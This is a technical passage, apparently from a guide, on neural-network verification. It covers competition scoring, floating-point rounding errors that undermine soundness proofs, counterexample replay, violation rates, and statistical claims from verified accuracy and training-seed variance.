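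| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A tool can be penalised for returning True when another tool refuted the property. It can also be penalised for returning False with no usable counterexample, or with one that failed the organisers' check. Only a penalty for a wrong True verdict is evidence that the tool's proofs are unreliable.

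Agate's total shows how misleading the combined count can be. Agate is an early prototype by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The numbers fit this explanation. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found 662 false properties and Agate received 661 penalties, and on the Collins Aerospace benchmark for component wear, both numbers are 17. Most of Agate's 955 penalties were probably for correct False verdicts with corrupted counterexamples. But if the other tools' proofs are right, at least 14 were for properties that are true, because on three benchmarks Agate has more penalties than there can be false properties.

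The totals do not show which kind of error NeuralSAT and nnenum made. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT returned 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 penalised answers, a total of 659, which is close to the 662 false properties. The 86 could be counterexamples that failed the check or false proofs. The difference matters to anyone relying on its True verdicts, and the files with the individual results should show which they are.

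The count also misses errors. Under the competition's rules, a True verdict counts as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes earns the same 10 points as a correct one. For problems whose answers are known, such as SAT ReLU, the organisers are considering judging future verdicts against those answers. Errors that are caught already carry a large penalty. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems correctly, but one penalty reduced its score from 590 to 440 points and put it behind vibecheck, which settled 53.

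Users can look for some bugs themselves by running the network on random inputs from the box and comparing the outputs with the verifier's bounds. If a verifier computed a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for the small network, an output of 1.2 at (1.0, 0.6) would expose the mistake. ACT includes such a check. Random sampling can find badly wrong bounds, but will usually miss an error that matters only in a small region like those in SoundnessBench.

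### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs can return True for a property that the deployed program violates. The proof usually assumes the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation.

The small network shows the difference. With δ = 0.2 the property is true, because y = 2·x2 never exceeds 1.2 on the square. But a computer that evaluates the network at (1.0, 0.6) in standard 64-bit arithmetic gets 1.2000000000000002. Although the excess is harmless, it makes the property false for the program.

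The order of operations also matters. A 64-bit floating-point number has room for 53 significant binary digits. Up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, it can represent every whole number, but the next one it can represent after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53 again. The same three numbers then have two different sums:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both sums are 1. Precision can also change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while 64-bit floating point gives the correct answer, 1.

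Every unit in a network adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can vary from run to run. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared several ways of running the same image network and found different rounding errors in each. They also found images that a complete verifier had certified as robust but that the running network misclassified after a permitted change.

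*No Soundness in the Real World* generalizes this observation by proving that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the exact output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they enclose every output that the deployed program can produce.

For example, a careful verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that its own rounding can't exclude the exact answer. Suppose it computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right. No step needs rounding, so it gets an interval from 1 to 1, which is correct for the real-valued sum. But if the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, it returns 0, which lies outside the interval.

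If the verifier adds in the same order as the program, it has to round the first sum, which becomes an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2. Subtracting 2^53 leaves an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer and the program's. The paper proves that interval bounds always cover the program's output when the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the program. If the program may add in any order, the bounds can be too narrow for some inputs, depending on the order the verifier uses.

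There seems to be no easy way to pick a safe order of addition in advance. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest possible result, and finding the order that does is suspected to be NP-hard. Linear bounds do not solve this, because verifiers evaluate the resulting formulas with interval arithmetic. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help either, because the deployed program still rounds. In experiments with networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, every verifier tested missed some of the harmful behaviour.

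How much this matters depends mostly on who trained the network. Murray tested Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which uses formally verified calculations with exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found false certificates only for L2 noise margins between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none at the margins people use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. Rounding errors in such networks are tiny, and most certified images pass the check comfortably.

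The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who can alter the weights. The search refuted 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates at the usual margins in modified versions of the same networks, which lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the changes because they had almost no effect on the network in exact arithmetic. Anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source should therefore account for rounding errors.

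Low precision is another reason for caution. With 16-bit numbers, the search found false certificates on the ordinary networks at margins up to about 0.009, which is still well below the usual margins but thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers.

### Guarding against rounding errors and bugs

One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. The check by Tobler and colleagues certifies a prediction if the top class leads each rival by more than L·ε. Murray's method extends this check by requiring the lead to exceed L·ε plus an allowance for the largest rounding error anywhere in the input set. Increasing L would not be enough, because rounding can change an output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical.

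The allowance only slightly reduced the number of images certified on most of the networks Murray tested, except on CIFAR-10, where the method certified noticeably fewer. Replacing part of the worst-case estimate with measurements of the network in higher precision recovered most of that loss. By comparison, a floating-point version of the older verifier ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance for 32-bit rounding was too large.

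Murray's guarantee covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh. It also assumes standard rounding rules. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so it may contain bugs.

Another option is to make the deployed program always add in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. A verifier that follows this arithmetic exactly gives sound bounds. But the verdict then applies only to that computing environment, and a new processor or an updated library could invalidate it.

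What a True verdict establishes also depends on the kind of soundness the tool offers. PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness" when it runs on an ordinary processor. That could mean only that PyRAT's own rounding does not invalidate its bounds on the real-valued network, so users should check whether the claim also covers the program they will deploy.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem with ordering. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01, so sums are exact in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. Products still need rounding, but the error is at most half a step. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this as a possible way to achieve practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend a similar approach.

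Rounding errors of half a step can still add up: with a step of 0.01, a unit with 784 inputs could accumulate an error of 784 × 0.005, or 3.92, if the program rounded every product separately. Designers can use finer steps or round only after adding, but they have to choose a format that suits the network. Converting the weights also changes the function, so a verdict on the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one, and the verifier must check the converted network.

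Bugs in the verifier call for a different remedy, which is to have it produce a proof that another program can check. For the small network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, the proof could consist of these steps:

x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.3, so both ReLUs are active

therefore y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

x2 ≤ 0.6, so y ≤ 1.2, which is below 1.25

x2 ≥ 0.4, so y ≥ 0.8, which is above 0.75

Checking this takes a few additions and comparisons. The checker does not depend on how the verifier found the proof, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to get right. An error in the search can waste time, but it can't produce a false verdict that the checker accepts.

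If the verifier had to split the problem, the proof must include an argument like this for every part and show that the parts cover the whole input set. A long search can therefore produce a very long proof. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing systems of this kind each work with one particular verifier, so they cannot test the others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for True verdicts as a longer-term goal for the competition.

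A checked proof would have exposed the bug in average pooling, provided the checker handled that layer correctly. It would not by itself account for rounding in the deployed program, because the steps above use exact numbers. It also would not catch a property file with reversed polarity, since a checker can only confirm that the proof matches the file.

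## What a False verdict establishes

With a False verdict, the verifier supplies a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on that input to check whether it breaks the property. A False verdict can therefore be trustworthy even if the verifier has many bugs. But one counterexample doesn't show how often the network fails, or whether the failure would matter to anyone using it.

### Replaying the counterexample

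Replaying a counterexample means checking that every input value lies within its bounds, then running the network and comparing the output with the requirement. For example, the earlier counterexample (1.0, 0.55) to the property with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 lies inside the square, and the network's output there is 1.1, above the limit of 1.05.

It is best to replay the input in the program that will be deployed, including any normalisation, because the verifier's copy of the network may behave differently. The organisers of VNN-COMP, Ladner and colleagues, similarly ignore the output listed in a counterexample file and compute it from the input themselves, because some tools omitted the output or gave one that didn't match.

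A failed replay leaves the property undecided, so the engineer should treat the verdict as Unknown. The input may be in the wrong units, or a bug may have corrupted it when the verifier exported it, as happened to Agate.

Some counterexamples, such as images with fractional brightness levels, pass the replay even though no sensor could produce them. Rounding each pixel to a whole level within its bounds and running the network again shows whether the rounded image still causes the failure.

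A verifier usually stops at the first counterexample it finds, which may not be the worst. The output at (1.0, 0.55) exceeds the limit by 0.05, but the output at (1.0, 0.6) is 1.2, which exceeds it by 0.15.

### When rounding decides the verdict

Replay is less conclusive when the output lands almost exactly on the limit. With δ = 0.2, the small network's property is true, provided the property file allows an output of exactly 1.2, but a 64-bit program breaks it at (1.0, 0.6), as mentioned earlier. The program computes:

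h1 = 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6

h2 = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

y = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2000000000000002

The replay shows a violation caused only by rounding. The computer stores 0.6 as a binary number slightly below 0.6, for which the exact output would be just under 1.2. But the first sum and the last subtraction both round up, which pushes the result over the limit.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks, the same input fails the replay for a different reason. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.6 is about 0.60000002, which is outside the square. The next lower 32-bit number, about 0.59999996, is inside, but the network then returns about 1.1999998, which is allowed.

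*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a violation caused by rounding. The activation function SoftSign computes x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, because its divisor is rounded up. This is a valid counterexample if the property concerns the deployed program, but not if it concerns the function on real numbers, so the engineer has to decide which of the two the property is about.

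Verifiers also make mistakes close to the limit. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers on 225 problems constructed so that every property was true. Several verifiers still returned False on some problems, often because of the numerical tolerances they use. In one type of problem, Troxell and colleagues used an optimisation solver to calculate a network's critical ε and set the noise margin to 0.999 times that value.

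For the small network with δ = 0.25, the same recipe gives ε = 0.124875. The highest output is then 1.24975, just 0.00025 below the limit. A verifier that counted any output within 0.001 of the limit as a violation would return False, and an exact replay would expose the error. Using margins above the critical ε, Troxell and colleagues found that one popular verifier returned True for false properties because of a bug in how it handled "or" in output requirements. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

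### How the competition judges counterexamples

While preparing the 2025 competition report, the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that there would therefore be two sets of results. In one set, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it. The other set allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The number of incorrect results differed greatly between the two.

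| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The number of incorrect results rises because a tolerance allows more counterexamples, and each of these can overturn another tool's True verdict. In the figures reported by Kaulen and colleagues, every tool in the table lost exactly as many correct True verdicts as it gained incorrect results. CORA's correct True verdicts, for example, fell from 926 to 908.

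It is hard to tell which set of results is closer to the truth. SobolBox bases its True verdicts on samples, so many of its 382 additional errors were probably real and went uncounted under the stricter check only because no counterexample passed it. For CORA and NeuralSAT, the totals don't show whether a proof was wrong or a counterexample fell just short of breaking a true property. In the ranking, NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum, and the other tools kept their places.

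The new rules for 2026 require the input to satisfy its bounds exactly. The organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and compare the output with the requirement. If the output violates the requirement with no tolerance applied, the tool gets 10 points and the counterexample can overturn another tool's True verdict. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets the 10 points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's verdict.

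Under these rules, two contradictory answers can both earn full points. With δ = 0.2, the input (1.0, 0.59996) gives the small network an output of 1.19992. This output is allowed but is within 10⁻⁴ of the limit, so a tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would get full points for an incorrect False verdict. A tool that correctly proved the property would also get full points.

The organisers allow no tolerance on the inputs because widening the input bounds changes the problem. The effect can be large, as it is for the network with the extra unit:

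y = h1 − h2 + 1000 · ReLU(x1 − 1.1)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the property is true, since the extra unit outputs zero everywhere in the square. If the check let x1 exceed its upper bound by one millionth, (1.100001, 0.6) would count as a valid input, and the network's output there, 1.201, violates the requirement. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, each correctly for the input region it checked. A tolerance on the output moves the limit by a known amount, but the effect of a tolerance on the input depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input.

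Some borderline cases remain unsettled under the new rules because the organisers' own run also rounds. If the small network's file used 64-bit numbers, (1.0, 0.6) would count in full at δ = 0.2 and overturn a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program makes such results reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation.

An engineer with one network can deal with rounding errors more easily than the organisers of a competition can. A steering angle doesn't need to be correct to sixteen digits, so the engineer could set δ to 0.2001 instead of 0.2, which leaves room for rounding and makes the property clearly true. An engineer who doubts that a counterexample is real can look for one that violates the requirement by more. Kaulen and colleagues similarly suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware.

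### How often the network fails

A False verdict shows that at least one input breaks the property, but not how many do. If the noise is spread evenly over the square, the small network fails 25 per cent of the time with δ = 0.15 and 5 per cent of the time with δ = 0.19, yet the verdict is False in both cases. The verdict would also be False for the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which random noise would almost never hit.

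Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, propose counting the violations instead. They define the violation rate as the share of the input set that breaks the property. In their example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must not be negative. If the inputs move in steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 combinations break the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

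The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains any input that breaks the requirement and any that meets it. If a box contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and repeats the two checks on each part. On the small network with δ = 0.15, halving the range of x2 three times produces eight slices. Every input in the two outermost slices breaks the requirement, apart from those exactly on the inner edge, and every input in the other six meets it. The requirement therefore fails on 25 per cent of the original box.

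With δ = 0.19, the failures lie below x2 = 0.405 and above 0.595. No cut ever falls exactly on these limits, so the method keeps halving boxes until it reaches the smallest step between inputs. This soon becomes impractical on larger networks, since every box can require two verification runs. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably much harder. They therefore also offer a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the violation rate, and this bound holds with high probability.

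If violations are common, plain sampling is enough to estimate their rate. A thousand random inputs would estimate the small network's violation rate at δ = 0.15 to within about three percentage points. The more elaborate methods are useful when violations are rare or when someone needs a guarantee about the rate.

The violation rate can be used to rank two networks that both get a False verdict, but it predicts how often a network will fail in service only if all inputs in the box are equally likely. Suppose the error in x2 follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier sensor example. The small network then fails about 1.2 per cent of the time at δ = 0.15 and about 0.15 per cent at δ = 0.19. If the sensor instead always reads 0.08 too high because of poor calibration, the output is always 1.16, so the network fails every time at δ = 0.15 and never at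 δ = 0.19.

### Counterexamples an expert would reject

A counterexample can also be an input on which the network's answer is reasonable. The slow aircraft in the MathWorks example was one, since "clear of conflict" was sensible advice. Similarly, if a sloppy handwritten 0 already looks a little like a 6, a small change may lead the network to answer 6, and a person looking at the altered image might agree.

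In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They ran α,β-CROWN on several networks, using about 1,000 images of digits and 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They classed each counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's answer. An image can have more than one acceptable label, so a smudged digit might count as either a 4 or a 9.

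Inspecting thousands of images by hand was impractical, so other classifiers replaced the expert, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, chose it for the altered image. By this test, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7 per cent) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4 per cent) were false positives. The paper's headline false-positive rates of 6.9 and 1.95 per cent match the results for only one network in each group, at a noise margin of 0.03.

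For those two networks, they also checked the counterexamples by hand.

| Images | Counterexamples | False positives according to the classifiers | False positives according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Photographs | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86 per cent for digits, but its own counts work out at 11.4.)

The classifiers were a poor substitute for people. People accepted the network's answer on 79 digits, but the classifiers accepted it on only 35 of those. The classifiers also accepted 13 answers that people considered wrong. This is to be expected because the classifiers are neural networks trained on the same kind of images, and an alteration that causes one network to make a mistake often does the same to others.

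Even by the human count, almost nine in ten counterexamples for digits were real mistakes. The noise margins were small, at 0.03 and 0.05, so most of the false positives probably come from images that were already ambiguous. Ambiguous images would then fail first, with clear ones following as the margin grows, and the share of false positives would fall. According to the classifiers, this share was indeed lower at 0.05 than at 0.03 for all three digit networks. It might well rise again at margins of 0.3 or more, where Tramèr and colleagues could turn one digit into another.

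Afzal and colleagues then changed the property. They collected the acceptable labels for the unaltered image and had the verifier search only for inputs that the network assigned to some other class. For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, an answer of 4 or 9 no longer counted as a violation, but an answer of 8 still did. On the same digit network, the number of counterexamples fell only from 695 to 682, but people now considered just 22 of them (3.2 per cent) to be false positives.

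With the weaker requirement, the number of real mistakes found rose from 616 to 660, because under the original property the verifier had sometimes stopped at an excusable answer when a worse one existed in the same box. The weaker requirement does not count excusable answers as failures, and the number of proofs also rose, from 294 to 307.

### Choosing a response

An engineer who gets a False verdict can reduce the noise margin, loosen the output tolerance, describe the input set more accurately or retrain the network. Any of these can change the verdict to True, so the engineer needs a reason for the choice beyond changing the verdict. The small network with δ = 0.15 illustrates a good reason.

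The critical ε is 0.075, so the property is true for any margin up to that value. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.07 is justified if new measurements show that the sensor is more accurate than its data sheet suggests, or if the manufacturer fits a better one. It is also justified if the correct output for the counterexample differs from that for the reference input, as in the aircraft example. If the sensor's errors do reach 0.1, a smaller margin only makes the test miss failures that can still occur.

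A looser δ is justified when the rest of the system can tolerate the larger change. In the steering example, the vehicle could tolerate a change of 0.25 degrees from sensor noise. If someone had picked 0.15 as a round number, raising δ to 0.25 would correct the specification and make the property true. Allowing several labels for an ambiguous digit similarly corrects a classifier's specification. The engineer should base the decision on what the vehicle can tolerate or what the digit could be, and record the change along with the original verdict.

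A better-shaped input set helps if the counterexamples are combinations of values that can't occur. For the two sensors that drift together, a requirement on h2 alone with δ = 0.15 is false on the square but true on the line of possible readings.

The same change doesn't help with the original output, y = 2·x2, because a shared drift of 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0.6), where y is still 1.2. Showing that one counterexample is unrealistic isn't enough, since a realistic one may remain. The engineer has to run the verifier again on the new input set.

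Retraining is the right response when the input is realistic, the output is unacceptable and the network reacts too strongly. To satisfy the property, the small network would have to become less steep, for example by computing y = 1.5·x2 + 0.25 near the reference input. Its output would then stay between 0.85 and 1.15.

But the steep slope may be correct. If the right output for a true x2 of 0.6 is 1.2, the flatter network's output of 1.15 is wrong even when the sensor is perfect. Any accurate network will then amplify the sensor's errors, and retraining can't fix that. An engineer should therefore check the retrained network's accuracy on clean data as well as its robustness.

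Adding a single counterexample to the training data may also just move the failure elsewhere in the box. Marzari and colleagues suggest training on many of the violating inputs and using the violation rate to measure progress. They also suggest using a list of violating inputs as a shield that blocks the network's action whenever one of them arrives. This can protect a network already in service, provided the system has a safe alternative action.

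## From verdicts on single inputs to a claim about the network

A verdict concerns one reference input, but an engineer choosing a network wants to know how it behaves on inputs in general. The usual approach is to verify the same property around many test inputs and count the verdicts.

### Verified accuracy

Verified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property at noise margin ε. The 66.0 per cent given earlier for a CIFAR-10 network is its verified accuracy at 2/255. Verified accuracy estimates the probability that the network gives the correct label to every input within ε of a randomly chosen reference input. Kielhöfer and colleagues call this probability robust accuracy, and others call it astuteness or certified accuracy.

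Suppose a verifier checks 100 test images at one margin, with these results.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any noise | 5 |
| Correct, verdict True | 68 |
| Correct, verdict False | 15 |
| Correct, verdict Unknown | 12 |

The verified accuracy is 68 per cent. If none of the 12 Unknown images is robust, 68 per cent is also the true share. If all of them are, the true share is 80 per cent. Assuming the definite verdicts are correct, the true share lies between these limits:

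True / all ≤ true share ≤ (True + Unknown) / all

The five misclassified images count as failures whatever the verifier returns, because a wrong answer can also be robust to noise. Some papers leave misclassified inputs out, which here gives 68 of 95, or 72 per cent. That figure measures how often noise can change a correct answer, but it can hide a loss of accuracy. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues trained one digit classifier in three ways and measured the critical ε on test images that each version classified correctly.

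| Training | Average critical ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.073 | 94.1% |
| Against a one-step attack | 0.223 | 97.8% |
| Against PGD, a stronger attack | 0.290 | 78.2% |

The last network ranks best by critical ε, but it misclassifies more than a fifth of the test images without any noise, so its verified accuracy can't exceed 78.2 per cent at any margin.

### Why Unknowns have to stay in the count

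Reporting the share of True verdicts among only the decided cases can overstate the network's robustness. In the example, this share is 68 of 83, or 82 per cent, which is above the highest possible value for all 100 images. Even for the 95 correctly classified images, it is accurate only if the undecided ones are robust as often as the decided ones.

There is little reason to expect that, because the Unknowns are mostly borderline cases, which take the verifier longest. The number of Unknowns also depends on the network. When Bosman and colleagues trained another digit classifier to resist attacks, it became more robust, but 59 to 69 times as many queries timed out as with ordinary training.

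Dropping Unknowns can also raise a network's score because the verifier is poor. A verifier that attempts proofs but never searches for counterexamples returns only True or Unknown, so every network for which it proves anything scores 100 per cent. A tool with a good counterexample search and a weak proof method biases the score downwards.

Counting Unknowns as failures gives a safe lower limit, but comparing two networks by that limit can mislead. If one network has 68 True verdicts out of 100 inputs and another has 60, the first may be easier to verify rather than more robust. The counts show which network is more robust only if the lower limit for one is above the upper limit for the other. With 12 Unknowns for the first network and 25 for the second, the ranges are 68 to 80 per cent and 60 to 85 per cent, so either network could be the more robust.

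### What a sample of inputs supports

Suppose 100 independently drawn inputs are all classified correctly and proved robust. If a share p of all inputs were not robust, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^100

If 3 per cent of inputs were not robust, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them only 4.8 per cent of the time. So if all 100 are proved robust, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of inputs are not robust. For n inputs, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that fewer than one input in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 proofs.

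Unknown verdicts weaken the result. With 98 True verdicts and two Unknowns, it is safest to count both Unknowns as failures, which raises the limit from 3 to about 6 per cent. In the earlier example, sampling error widens the range from 68 to 80 per cent to roughly 58 to 87 per cent.

The calculation requires independent inputs drawn from the distribution the network will face. A hundred consecutive frames from one video are nearly the same image, so they count as far fewer than a hundred independent inputs. A sample of road signs photographed in summer supports no claim about signs covered in snow. A benchmark doesn't qualify either if its designers removed easy or fragile images.

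Even with a perfect sample, the result bounds how often the network fails but doesn't show which inputs are safe. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) treats such an evaluation as a way to compare networks.

They also make it faster by verifying several boxes together. Their tool, BaVerLy, groups images that the network puts in the same class and that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It carries each box through the first layers separately and then merges the results. Merging the boxes at the input would add too many unrealistic images, since even the two closest digits in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel. BaVerLy then attempts one proof for the remaining layers. If the proof succeeds, the property is True for every box in the group. If it fails, the tool picks out one suspect box, verifies it alone and continues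 with the rest.

The method remains complete, so grouping the boxes doesn't add Unknown verdicts by making the proof coarser. On digits and CIFAR-10 images, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the boxes one by one. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

### The distribution of critical ε

Verified accuracy at one margin can be a poor predictor of verified accuracy at another. Bosman and colleagues therefore computed the critical ε for many images and studied the distribution of these values. They used 12 fully connected digit classifiers common in verification research, all trained in the ordinary way. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly.

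This gave 2,301 combinations of network and image. For each one, they searched 200 margins from 0.001 to 0.399, running two queries at a time with a limit of one hour each. The searches used about 8,100 hours of processor time. Where timeouts or memory errors left a gap between the largest proved margin and the smallest one with a counterexample, they recorded the proved margin, which is equivalent to counting an Unknown as a failure. This affected under 3 per cent of cases.

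For any given margin, these values give the share of correctly classified training images that are robust. Two of the networks, net and relu_4_1024, swap ranks as the margin grows.

| | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Smallest critical ε | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Average critical ε | 0.042 | 0.073 |

At some margin between 0.012 and 0.04, the two shares are about equal. Someone who tested only at that margin would conclude that the networks were equally robust, although relu_4_1024 has more very fragile images and more very robust ones. The networks also differ in which images are fragile. The rank correlation between their critical values, which would be 1 if the images ranked in the same order for both, was only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images.

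For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test showed no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Most values in such a distribution are fairly small and a few are very large. If this held generally, an engineer could fit the curve to a small sample of inputs and estimate how many others fail at any given margin.

The evidence for a log-normal shape is limited. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 images for five of the networks, the same test no longer supported that shape. They attribute this to the test, which they say becomes too strict with large samples of rounded values. The shape may instead be only approximately log-normal, and 100 images may have been too few to reveal the difference. Most of the digit networks with adversarial training failed the test even with the smaller samples.

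The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which suggests that they carry over to new images of the same kind. On harder data, the verifier limits the method. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, no query succeeded for 62 per cent of the test images. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

### Choosing the failure share first

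The robustness margin that Kielhöfer and colleagues propose condenses the distribution into one number. The engineer chooses an acceptable share σ of failing inputs, such as 0.05, and looks up the margin ε_σ below which that share of the critical values lies:

P(critical ε < ε_σ) = σ

With 100 critical values and σ = 0.05, the estimate is roughly the fifth smallest value. The number of values below the true margin varies from sample to sample, following a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.05. A 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from the second smallest value to the eleventh smallest. With 20 values the method is unreliable, because there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) that none of them lies below the true margin.

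Assuming a log-normal distribution makes better use of the data than simple counting, because every value helps locate the curve. Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the two methods on three of the digit networks, using critical values for 1,000 images. They drew random samples of 10 to 850 values, 1,000 for each size, and checked how often each method identified the more robust of two networks. The log-normal method did so reliably with about 100 values, while simple counting needed at least 200. When the data were insufficient, both methods usually reported a tie rather than naming the wrong network.

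Networks trained for robustness are the most likely to need such a comparison, but the log-normal assumption fails for many of them. Counting is safer for those networks, even though it requires twice as many values.

The choice of σ can also determine which network ranks as more robust. At σ = 0.05, net has a larger robustness margin than another network, net_256x4, although net's average critical ε on training images is much smaller (0.042 against 0.072). An engineer who can accept failures on half of the inputs would prefer net_256x4, but few applications allow that many failures.

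A small sample can mislead here too. On the training images that Bosman and colleagues used, the margin at σ = 0.05 was below 0.012 for relu_4_1024 and at least 0.013 for net. But with 1,000 images, Kielhöfer and colleagues found the two networks equally robust at this σ.

### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns one finished network. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained the same small image classifier ten times with different seeds. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent for handwritten digits or 84 per cent for detecting frost in pictures of Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

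| Images | ε | Average proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Test accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points for digits and 0.198 for frost. But the best and worst digit networks differed by 83 points in the share of inputs proved robust.

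Part of this spread comes from the margins at which Le and Cao measured it. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the margin, so a network whose critical values are all 0.001 smaller than another's can score about 30 points lower. The seeds may differ much less in critical ε than in these percentages.

The figures also count only successful proofs, so a timeout lowers the score as much as a counterexample does. In Bosman and colleagues' study, digit networks with ordinary training had average critical values between 0.027 and 0.073, several times the margins tested here. Many of the missing proofs could therefore be timeouts, in which case the differences between seeds are partly differences in how easy the networks are to verify.

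Either way, the spread between seeds matters when comparing training methods. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none gave a confidence interval. If results have a standard deviation of 11.8 points between seeds, as for Mars frost at 0.0009, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 11.8, or about 17 points. A gain of 5 points would then be very weak evidence that one method is better. The surveyed papers used other networks and often trained them specifically for provable robustness, which may make results steadier, so their gains could still be real. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether they are.

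Someone who wants to deploy one network could train ten with different seeds and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that the best seed's advantage may not carry over to new inputs. They split the 100 images into two halves and measured how well the seeds' scores on one half correlated with their scores on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits, so a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other, but it fell as low as 0.31 for Mars frost.

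Choosing the best of ten networks seems reasonable if the engineer then verifies it on fresh inputs. The proofs hold however the engineer chose the network, but the score that led to its selection is probably too high, because some of the network's lead may be luck with those images.

### The share of failing inputs inside a box

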